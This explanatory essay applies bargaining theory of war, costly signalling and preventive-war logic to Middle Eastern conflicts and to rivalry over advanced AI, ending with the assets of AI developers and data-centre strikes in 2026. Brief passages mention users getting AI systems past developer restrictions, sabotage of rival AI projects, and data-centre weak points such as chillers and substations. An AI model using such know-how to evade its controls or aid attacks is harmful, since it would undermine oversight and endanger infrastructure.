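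Slantchev's *principle of convergence* is that fighting stops being useful once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who would win. This helps explain why most wars end in a settlement before either army collapses. It also gives a weak state a reason to attack a strong one that overestimates it. The weak state can fight briefly, settle, and get better terms than it would have if everyone had known the truth.

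*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) disputes the claim that offers steadily improve. In Slantchev's model, the two sides take turns making offers at fixed intervals, so rejecting one always means fighting another battle. When the sides can choose when to make or accept an offer, they learn just as much from the fighting but stop narrowing their differences. Each holds to an extreme demand until much of the war is over, hoping the other will give in. This is close to a war of attrition, and the two sides may not settle even when they understand each other's strength quite well.

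### The case that a draw prepares the next war

A defeated state may lose the means or the will to continue a dispute. After a draw, each side still has the means and the will, and has just watched the other fight. The British navy, for example, developed better armour-piercing shells after Jutland because too many of its old shells had broken up on German armour.

This kind of learning can bring the optimism back. Suppose A and B each correct their mistakes after the draw, and each believes the changes have added 0.1 to its chance of winning. Each knows its own reforms but very little about its rival's. Their estimates are now 0.65 and 0.60, so they want at least 55 and 50. That adds up to 105, so the range has closed again, although both may be better informed about the last war than ever. In this example, the estimates can rise by a total of 0.15 before a deal becomes impossible. What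 rivals learn from a draw therefore goes out of date, probably faster when weapons are changing quickly.

The bargaining account also doesn't guarantee peace without a signed agreement, because the present division may not be one that both sides would accept. After the draw in the table, A would accept a share of at least 45 and B at least 40. If A already holds 50, both can leave things as they are. If A holds 70, B has only 30 and would rather fight unless A gives something up. An unspoken truce is safest when neither side could expect to increase its share by fighting.

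Rivals also learn from a fight how much they stand to lose by fighting, and this can matter more than the odds of victory. The side in the running example held back because attacking offered a gain of 40 but added 68 in expected losses, assuming a 40% chance of losing its asset. If a first clash convinces it that the true chance is 60%, the added loss rises to 108 and it becomes more cautious. If the enemy's weapons perform badly and it lowers its estimate to 20%, the added loss falls to 28 and it attacks. Its chance of winning has not changed in either case. An indecisive clash can therefore make rivals either more or less willing to fight again.

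### What happened after 2,973 disputes

Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, tested whether the length of peace after a dispute depends more on how the dispute ends on the ground or on how the two sides settle it. They followed pairs of states after 2,973 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. In a militarised dispute, a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most such disputes stop well short of war. The study used survival analysis to measure how long each pair went without a new dispute.

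The "outcome" is the military result, such as a victory or a stalemate. The "settlement" is whether one side dictated terms, the two sides negotiated them, or there were none. Imposed settlements were the most stable. Once the researchers took settlements into account, the outcome had no significant effect on how long the peace lasted.

A draw may be a disadvantage even though a stalemate in itself did not make renewed conflict detectably more likely than a victory did. Imposed settlements are the most durable kind of ending, and a side can seldom impose one after a stalemate. If victory helps mainly by allowing the winner to impose a settlement, then comparing disputes with the same kind of settlement removes most of that benefit from the results. Quackenbush and Venteicher also note that later disputes between the same two states tend to be more severe than earlier ones, which fits the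 view that rivals prepare for the next dispute.

Three studies of cease-fires after actual wars reach different conclusions about whether a good agreement helps peace last. Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasted longer when the agreement was stronger. Measures like demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions to deal with incidents affected how long it lasted. She allowed for other influences, including how decisive the victory was and how heavy the war's losses were.

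Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover the peace after every cease-fire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. They found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, but that peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. This benefit faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

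Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of wars. Fortna's wars began after the Second World War, while Lo and colleagues went back to 1914 and so included both world wars. There have been far fewer wars than disputes, so adding a few large ones or one new explanation can change the result considerably. Also, if governments write the strictest agreements where they most expect trouble, those agreements will look less useful than they are.

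Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, think a cease-fire's terms matter more than how they are enforced. Inspectors and buffer zones make it harder to cheat, but they are often not enough if one side believes another war would get it a better deal. Werner and Yuen found that cease-fires made under pressure from outsiders were significantly more likely to fail, and that cease-fires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistent outcomes.

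That second finding fits the calculation about learning, in which eight victories in ten were much more informative than an even split. It suggests that an inconclusive war, with successes on both sides, leaves the two governments with different ideas of what terms would be fair. The finding about outsiders conflicts with Fortna's less than it seems to, because forcing two sides to stop fighting before either wants to is different from guaranteeing terms they already accept, even if the same country often does both.

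Overall, this evidence is unfavourable to draws, because an indecisive contest cannot provide dictated terms, a new government in the loser's capital or a clear run of victories. But these studies compared settlements and battles, and none singled out rivals that each still held something they could not replace in time. They therefore cannot show whether fear of losing such an asset would have kept the peace anyway.

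### Israel and Hezbollah, 2006 to 2023

Statistics of this kind cannot explain a particular war, and theories may not do much better. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single outbreak is like explaining a single coin toss. Two Middle Eastern cases can still help show what rivals learn from an indecisive fight, because the rivals in the first mostly held back for seventeen years afterward, while those in the second were at war again within nine months.

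Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party and armed movement that Iran funds and arms. On 12 July 2006 its fighters crossed into Israel, killed several soldiers and captured two more. Israel responded by bombing Lebanon and later sent in ground troops. The war lasted 34 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into northern Israel and was still firing when the United Nations arranged a cease-fire. By then Israel had neither recovered the captured soldiers nor defeated Hezbollah.

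Both sides said fairly openly what they had learned. In a television interview that August, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. He had misjudged how forcefully Israel would respond, which is different from misjudging who would win. In Israel, an official inquiry led by the retired judge Eliyahu Winograd severely criticised the government and the army for entering the war without a clear plan.

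Over the following years, each side made the next war look worse for the other. General Gadi Eisenkot, who led Israel's northern command, warned in 2008 that any village from which Hezbollah fired would suffer what the Dahiya district of Beirut had suffered in 2006. Hezbollah's arsenal grew from perhaps 15,000 rockets and missiles to 150,000 by common estimates. Hezbollah hid them in villages and tunnels, so Israel could not count on destroying them in a first strike. Israel could now expect great damage to its cities and power stations, and Hezbollah to the towns where its supporters lived.

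Israel and Hezbollah did not stop attacking each other altogether, but neither wanted to turn an incident into a war. Israel bombed weapons shipments in Syria, and Hezbollah sometimes responded, usually with a single limited attack. In September 2019 it fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli army vehicle. Israeli newspapers reported that the army then flew soldiers with fake wounds to hospital, apparently so that Hezbollah would think it had taken its revenge.

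Fear of loss was probably not the only restraint. From about 2013 Hezbollah had thousands of fighters in the Syrian civil war and was poorly placed to fight on a second front. The UN force in southern Lebanon, which the Security Council had authorised to grow from about 2,000 troops to as many as 15,000, may have helped to contain incidents, but it did not enforce the cease-fire's main term, which barred Hezbollah's weapons from the area near the border. Based on Werner and Yuen's findings, a truce that outsiders had pushed for after an inconclusive war was unlikely to last, but this one lasted much longer than they would have predicted.

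Hezbollah began firing again on 8 October 2023, the day after the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Hezbollah wanted to support Hamas without starting a full war, and for eleven months both sides kept the fighting mostly near the border. But Israel now saw waiting as more dangerous. A neighbour it had believed was deterred had just attacked it by surprise, and tens of thousands of people had left their homes in northern Israel for fear of another attack.

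In September 2024 Israel set off explosives it had hidden in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios, bombed the group's missile stores and killed Nasrallah. Hezbollah's rockets did far less damage than Israelis had feared. Israeli intelligence had spent much of the time since 2006 preparing for this war. The 2006 draw therefore had the effects both theories predicted. It made the two sides careful for years and showed the Israelis what they would have to do better.

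### Israel and Iran, 2024 to 2026

Israel and Iran do not share a border, and for decades they fought through allies, assassinations and sabotage. Hezbollah's rockets did much to deter Israel from bombing Iran directly. In April 2024, after Israel had killed several Iranian officers in Damascus, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Israel responded with only a small strike. In October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. More got through, but they did limited damage, and Israel responded by bombing Iranian air defences and missile factories.

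Both exchanges ended quickly and settled nothing. They looked like successful deterrence from a distance, but Israel had learned that it could stop most of what Iran fired and that its aircraft could reach targets in Iran. Meanwhile, Hezbollah had lost most of its leaders and much of its arsenal. In the terms of the running example, Israel now expected to lose much less by attacking, while the prize, destroying Iran's nuclear programme, was as valuable to it as ever.

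Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of nuclear talks. It bombed nuclear and military sites and killed senior commanders and scientists. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in reply, while Hezbollah stayed out of the fighting. American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, and two days later President Trump announced a cease-fire. About 30 people had died in Israel and more than 1,000 in Iran.

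The contest was lopsided but indecisive. Iran kept its government and many of its missiles, and international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The fighting stopped without a written settlement, after an outside power pressed both sides to halt. This is close to the kind of cease-fire Werner and Yuen found most likely to fail.

Israel had little reason to think another round would be unbearable. It had lost drones over Iran but no pilots. Its chief worry was that the defenders had used interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, faster than factories could replace them. This may have been a good reason to stop in June, but it became a weaker one with each month of production. Meanwhile, Iran was rebuilding its missile force, which gave Israel a reason not to wait too long.

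Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, this time with the United States taking part from the start. The war spread across the region, and Iran's retaliation hit data centres in the Gulf states.

| | Israel and Hezbollah after 2006 | Israel and Iran after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At risk in another war | Israeli cities and infrastructure; Hezbollah's arsenal and its supporters' towns | Israeli cities, behind strong defences; Iran's leaders, missiles and nuclear sites |
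| Learned from the fighting | Both: war costs more than expected | Israel: war costs less than feared |
| Changed before the next war | Israel's fear of surprise attack, and its intelligence on Hezbollah | Israel's supply of interceptors, and Iran's missile force |

The return to war is hard to explain by the idea that rivals fight because they disagree about their strength. By the summer of 2025 Iran must have had a fairly accurate view of Israeli air power, and the two governments' estimates were presumably closer than they had been two years earlier, which should have made some deals acceptable to both. But Israel and the United States wanted Iran to give up uranium enrichment and limit its missiles. Iran would need both to resist whatever they demanded next, so it could accept that it was the weaker side and still refuse terms that would weaken it further.

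## Why a rival may strike anyway, and how restraint can be shown

Iran had reason to refuse terms after the war of June 2025 because neither Israel nor the United States could bind itself not to demand more later. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise fails to reassure because the side making it will later gain by breaking it. The same problem can lead a side to launch a *preventive attack*, starting a war now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

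### Fighting before the balance shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a preventive attack can make sense even when both sides know everything about each other and war would leave both worse off. Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

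If the two states fight now, the declining state can expect 48 a year (0.6 × 80) and the rising state 32. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would be better for both. But from next year the rising state could expect 64 a year from a war (0.8 × 80), so it would no longer accept 45, and the declining state could keep at most 36. Even if the rising state handed over the whole 100 this year to compensate, the declining state would have only 424 after ten years, compared with 480 from fighting, so it attacks.

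Both states would welcome a guarantee that the rising one will not exploit its strength. But both know the guarantee would be worthless once that state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

A slower decline does not lead to war, as the table shows.

| Declining state's chance of winning from next year | Most it can keep each year from then on | Yearly average from fighting now |
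|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 48 |
| 40% | 52 | 48 |
| 35% | 48 | 48 |
| 20% | 36 | 48 |

Powell's general rule is that a sufficiently patient state attacks if the decline in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. Here the decline is 0.4, the surviving share is 0.8 and the destroyed share is 0.2. The product is 0.32, so a sufficiently patient state attacks. In the condition for restraint, such a decline appears as a low or negative value of continued peace (G).

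If a war would destroy half the prize or more, no decline is steep enough to justify an attack. Very destructive weapons therefore protect a rising state, but only while a later war would be just as destructive. If the rising state will later be able to win without damage, it could then take everything. Its rival would therefore prefer a ruinous war today, which would bring it 30 a year (0.6 × 50), to getting nothing.

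Powell found the same mechanism behind first-strike advantages. A side that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, which shifts the odds toward the rival just as a new weapon would. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, no peaceful division is stable when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

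Concessions can also shift the odds of winning a war if the thing conceded is a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon had shown that such a dispute need not end in war if each concession weakens the side making it only slightly, because that side always prefers giving up a little more to fighting. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a river, would change the odds a great deal. Iran may have seen giving up its enrichment plants as a concession of this kind.

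Powell thinks that rivals' lack of information, the previous section's main explanation for war, fits the 1930s badly. Britain began the decade unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

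The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Governments that attack usually say they feared the future, so Taylor may have trusted their explanations too much. In research introduced on Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war usually come from a decision to arm, above all with nuclear weapons. A rival can try to deter the other side from arming by threatening to attack, but it must be able to see whether the other side is doing so.

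Restraint can also break down without any shift in strength, because deterring a rival costs money every year. If deterrence costs 10 a year and a war sure to remove the rival would cost 100, war is cheaper for anyone who looks more than ten years ahead. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had many nuclear weapons. He wrote to his Secretary of State that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. In the event, the United States kept paying for deterrence.

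### Four kinds of costly signal

A rising state that means no harm has to make its promise of restraint believable, even though an aggressive state can make the same promise. It may need a *costly signal*, an act that is believable because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders *sink costs* when they pay for something at once, and *tie their hands* when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

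In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of costly signal by considering when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Over time | No | Running a nuclear base in an ally's country |
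| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Signing a treaty to defend an ally |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, a sender that keeps its word recovers some of the cost | Building bomb shelters |

Most real signals combine several kinds. Mobilising troops costs money that a government cannot recover, but it also improves the chance of winning. Building a nuclear base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost for as long as it stays open. Quek estimates that one American nuclear base in Europe costs about $260 million a year to run, while building special nuclear weapons storage at all the European airbases cost $384 million.

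Reducible costs are less familiar. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive in peacetime but reduce the number of lives a country would lose in a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received that report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

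In December 2017 Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds of signal made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. The participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a general staff would judge a promise to hold back.

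Governments seem reluctant to use the two signals that theorists have studied most, sinking costs and tying their own hands. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the academic literature and found almost no clear case of a state that sank costs purely as a signal. States preferred to spend on improving their chances in a war or on paying some of its costs in advance. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on the subject, argues that states also avoid tying their hands because they fear getting dragged into the wrong war. Schelling had treated the small American garrison in West Berlin as a tripwire, because the soldiers' deaths would force the United States to fight. Reiter argues that governments keep a way out of such commitments.

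CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four kinds of signal to AI policy. For instance, a public commitment to test AI models is a tying-hands signal, and the cost of complying with a licensing rule is a sunk-cost signal.

Most of this work concerns threats, and a promise of restraint often requires the opposite action. Bomb shelters, for example, make a threat of war more believable and a promise of peace less believable. To use a reducible cost to reassure a rival, a state would have to spend money that it could recover by not fighting.

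### A state about to gain decisive power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to advanced AI, asking how the United States could reassure a rival that expected AI to give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide such an advantage, but a rival might attack simply because it feared that it would. American companies, rather than the government, are building the most capable systems, but this may not reassure a rival. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

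In the model, State A will gain a decisive advantage unless State B attacks first. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses a signal and how much to spend on it. B sees the signal and then either attacks, which ends the game, or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate B.

The table's payoffs exclude the cost of any signal and use invented figures in place of the model's symbols. A preventive attack costs each side c, here 40. If an aggressive A dominates B, A gains V_D, here 100, and B loses V_B, here 200.

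| | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and A dominates B | 0 | 100 | −200 |

Without any signal, B attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that A is aggressive, because 20% of 200 is 40.

Suppose A tries to prove its restraint by burning a large sum of money. A restrained A would burn up to 40 to prevent the attack. An aggressive A would burn up to 140, because it would avoid losing 40 and then gain 100. An aggressive A can therefore match anything a restrained A would pay, so B learns nothing. If A burned more than 40, B would have reason to suspect that A is aggressive, since only an aggressive state could gain from doing so.

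Sinking costs can make a threat credible because the state that cares most about a dispute usually gains most from being believed. When A wants to show restraint, sinking costs is less convincing because an aggressive state gains most from its rival's trust. The expense also doesn't restrain A later, unless A commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Installment costs don't restrain A either, because it pays them whether or not it dominates B.

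Tying hands can work, though it need not reveal which kind of state A is. If A would suffer a penalty of at least 100 for dominating B, even an aggressive A would gain nothing by doing so, and B could safely wait. Both kinds of A would agree to such a penalty and then hold back. A reducible cost works the same way. A could hand over a deposit worth at least 100 and get it back only if it left B alone.

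In both cases the penalty has to match what an aggressive state could gain, which may be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a state that had become so powerful. A deposit that looks huge today could become trivial if AI made the country much richer.

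The *type shift problem* is that a restrained state may not stay restrained. An election can bring in new leaders, and people who never wanted to dominate anyone may change their minds once they can. If a restrained A has a chance p of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage, B waits only if p is no more than c divided by V_B, which is 20% in the example. If B thought its survival was at stake and put the loss at 4,000, the limit would be 1%. This danger matters less if the penalty is already large enough to stop an aggressive state, because new leaders would then seek domination only if they valued it more than anyone had allowed for when setting the penalty.

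### Giving up the power to attack

A state could avoid both problems by making itself unable to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI systems without the abilities needed to dominate other countries, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyber-attacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, even if their operator orders them to.

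Nobody can yet reliably limit what an AI system will do or verify that a rival's systems are limited. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no others existed, perhaps by tracking computing power across the United States. An AI system that did only harmless research might still produce an invention with military uses or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make every generation pass the limits on to the next, but mistakes in the limits would then be very hard to correct.

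Other proposals restrict the weapons. An "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have reason to trick it into firing first, and a rival would have reason to trick it into not responding. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. Either restriction would reassure a rival only if it covered most of the arsenal and the owner could not secretly remove it.

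The most concrete proposal for a deposit is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This arrangement needs no date for returning the deposit, after which an aggressive state could do as it liked. The United States could try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

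The United States could take some smaller steps now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one. Patell and Guest expect each step to be weak alone but hope that several together would be enough. Some could also backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

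### When some doubt helps

The finding about sunk costs depends on both kinds of A losing about the same amount from a preventive attack. In the example, a restrained A would outbid an aggressive one only if the restrained A would lose more than 140 from the attack instead of 40, and it is hard to see why it would.

The pressure on B to attack rests on less plausible assumptions. The model treats A's advantage as certain if B waits and impossible if B attacks. If an attack worked only half the time, B would have to see a 40% chance that A was aggressive before attacking, instead of 20%.

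B may also doubt that decisive power is possible or that A will be the one to get it. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that A will get it. B then sees only a 30% chance that A will gain the advantage, and it attacks only if it thinks A is more than 67% likely to be aggressive. A would still learn nothing useful from burning money, and it would still take a penalty of 100 to stop an aggressive A for certain. But A no longer has to remove B's worry entirely. It only has to keep B's estimate that A is aggressive below 67%, and diplomacy or a change in the law might be enough.

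Doubt about whether A will become dominant makes B less likely to strike first, because the model starts by assuming that A's dominance is certain. Uncertainty about what a rival had to lose, by contrast, made a first strike more likely. Restraint is also easier to show if B expects A's lead to be temporary, since A has to keep its promise only until B catches up. Doubt helps much less if B thinks its survival is at stake. With a loss of 4,000, B would attack once it saw more than about a 3% chance that A was aggressive, even allowing for its doubts about whether A would gain the advantage.

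Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues are among those who think it likely. They propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Limits that nobody negotiates

Rivals can also hold back without sending costly signals or making promises. *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957) starts with people who have to coordinate without talking. Asked where they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time, many people chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each person chooses the station because they expect the other to choose it too, even if it isn't the best place to meet.

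Schelling thought that enemies could find limits to a war in the same way. Each side needs to know where the other is likely to stop, so a limit has to be simple enough for both to recognise. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Both could understand "no gas" without explanation, but if they had allowed some gas, they could hardly have settled how much, where and against whom without talking.

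Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling's list of several such limits in the Korean War. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan.

These limits need no court to enforce them, because a side that crosses one gives its enemy reason to expect worse. If American bombers had crossed the Yalu, China could not have known where they would stop, and it would have had less reason to spare Pusan or Japan. Crossing a recognised line, like breaking a public promise, therefore has consequences beyond the damage done that day.

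The most important such limit is on the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers cut their arsenals drastically. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), notes that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Israel did not use them in 1973 against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although there were no civilians nearby. The Soviet Union did not use them during its long and disastrous war in Afghanistan, where it faced no nuclear-armed enemy. Fear of retaliation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Schelling thought these weapons are unique largely because people see them as unique.

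One side may fail to see a line that the other considers obvious. In October 1950 China warned, through India's ambassador in Beijing, that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The American government took this for a bluff, its troops crossed, and China entered the war. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* criticises Schelling's theory for presupposing that both sides share a process for reaching agreements, spoken or not. The Admiralty's secret line in the North Sea in 1916 was not a tacit limit, because the Germans could not recognise it or offer one of their own in return.

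A tacit limit also depends on each side's fear of how the other would respond to a breach, so it gives little protection against a state that expects to be safe from retaliation. Rivals in AI would have to settle on a limit while they were still fairly equal, and AI has few obvious stopping points because its abilities mostly improve gradually. They might settle on a round figure for computing power, if each could see when the other exceeded it. The figure would be arbitrary, as was the 38th parallel, which two American officers chose from a map in August 1945.

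## What AI developers can lose, and the data-centre attacks of 2026

Any limit that AI rivals settled on would protect assets unlike a battle fleet. A *frontier AI developer*, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models, owns buildings as large and immobile as a dockyard, but its models fit on a few hard drives. The developer's replacement loss depends on whether an attacker can reach the buildings, the models or both. Attacks on data centres in two wars in 2026 give some evidence of how much loss such attacks cause and whether fear of them restrains anybody.

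### What a frontier developer owns

A data centre houses computers and the power supply and cooling they need. Developers describe the largest ones by how much electricity they draw. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Early in 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

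Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, has a budget of $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first fifth of the capacity was due to start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Developers can sometimes build faster, as in 2024, when Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused Memphis factory in about four months.

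Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia received about $35 billion. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the best chips, so a developer that lost a great many would have to compete with everyone else for new ones. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a developer that lost five-year-old chips would replace them with better ones and lose much less than it originally paid. A company under sanctions cannot buy those better chips, so the same old chip can have a much larger R in Moscow than in California.

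Power can take the longest to secure. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that the largest new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and makers of large transformers and gas turbines have had backlogs of years. If a fire destroys the computers but spares the substation, the owner can rebuild without rejoining the queue. An attacker who knows this may target the electrical equipment instead. Cooling is also vulnerable. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

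A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a developer can copy them within hours and keep copies on several continents. Destroying every copy would be very hard. Stealing one is easier, and the owner might not notice, because its own copies would still be there. The thief would have a finished model without paying to train it, but would still need chips to run it.

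Developers rarely publish what training costs. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was multiplying by 2.4 each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. That suggests a large run in 2026 costs several hundred million dollars. Much of this pays for the use of chips that the developer still has afterwards, so adding it to the price of the data centre would count some money twice.

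Copied weights also reduce the loss when a data centre burns down, provided the developer has spare capacity at other sites. Suppose a cluster earns $1 billion a month and would take $40 billion and 18 months to rebuild. Its R is $58 billion, which is the rebuilding cost plus $18 billion in lost earnings. If other sites can do half its work, R falls to $49 billion. A training run can also resume from its last saved copy, but only if other chips are free.

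Staff expertise is harder to copy than model weights, although colleagues can share much of it. A developer can lose staff to a competitor without any attack. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Hiring a replacement may take months, and training an inexperienced one takes years. States have also killed experts to set back a rival's programme, as Israel did with Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

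Finally, a developer that is some months ahead of its nearest competitor can lose that lead. Suppose being ahead earns it an extra 10 a month, and the competitor will match its present model in six months. If the developer stopped work, its lead would be worth 60 today, 30 in three months and nothing in six. Even if nobody attacks, it has to keep spending to stay ahead. A strike that stopped its work for six months would erase the lead even if insurance paid for every chip, and theft of its weights could end the lead almost at once. If the competitor also lost six months, the gap between them would stay the same, but a third developer would gain on both.

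The times in the table are rough, and they assume that the owner has money and that suppliers will sell to it.

| Asset | Can the owner keep a copy? | Time to replace | Main ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | No, but it can have spare capacity elsewhere | One to three years, or months in an existing building | Bombing, sabotage, fire |
| Chips | No | Months, or years under sanctions | Bombing, smoke and water, export bans |
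| Power connection | No | Two to seven years | Attacks on substations |
| Model weights | Yes | Hours from a copy, months without one | Theft |
| Staff | Partly | Months to hire, years to train | Better offers, resignation, killing |
| Lead | No | Perhaps never | Competitors' progress, theft, a long stoppage |

### Two wars reach the cloud

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations. This was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026). Government data centres had been attacked before. In February 2022, a missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's reserve data centre in Kyiv, according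 to *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), from the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

It is less certain that Iran meant to hit the AWS site in Bahrain that morning. An Iranian news agency said Iran targeted the site, but *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike.

The table combines these accounts with ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The July entries are Iranian claims reported in AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* and L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait* (2026).

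| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | Two AWS sites in the UAE, with damage to a third in Bahrain |
| 11 March | Apparently the United States or Israel | Data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, Tehran |
| 1 April | Iran | AWS in Bahrain |
| 2 April | Iran, by its own account | Oracle in Dubai |
| 21 and 24 July | Iran, by its own account | AWS in Bahrain |
| September | Russia | Data centres and telephone companies in Kyiv |
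| 8, 9 and 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank's data centre and AI hub in Balakovo |
| 18 October | Ukraine | Site serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg |

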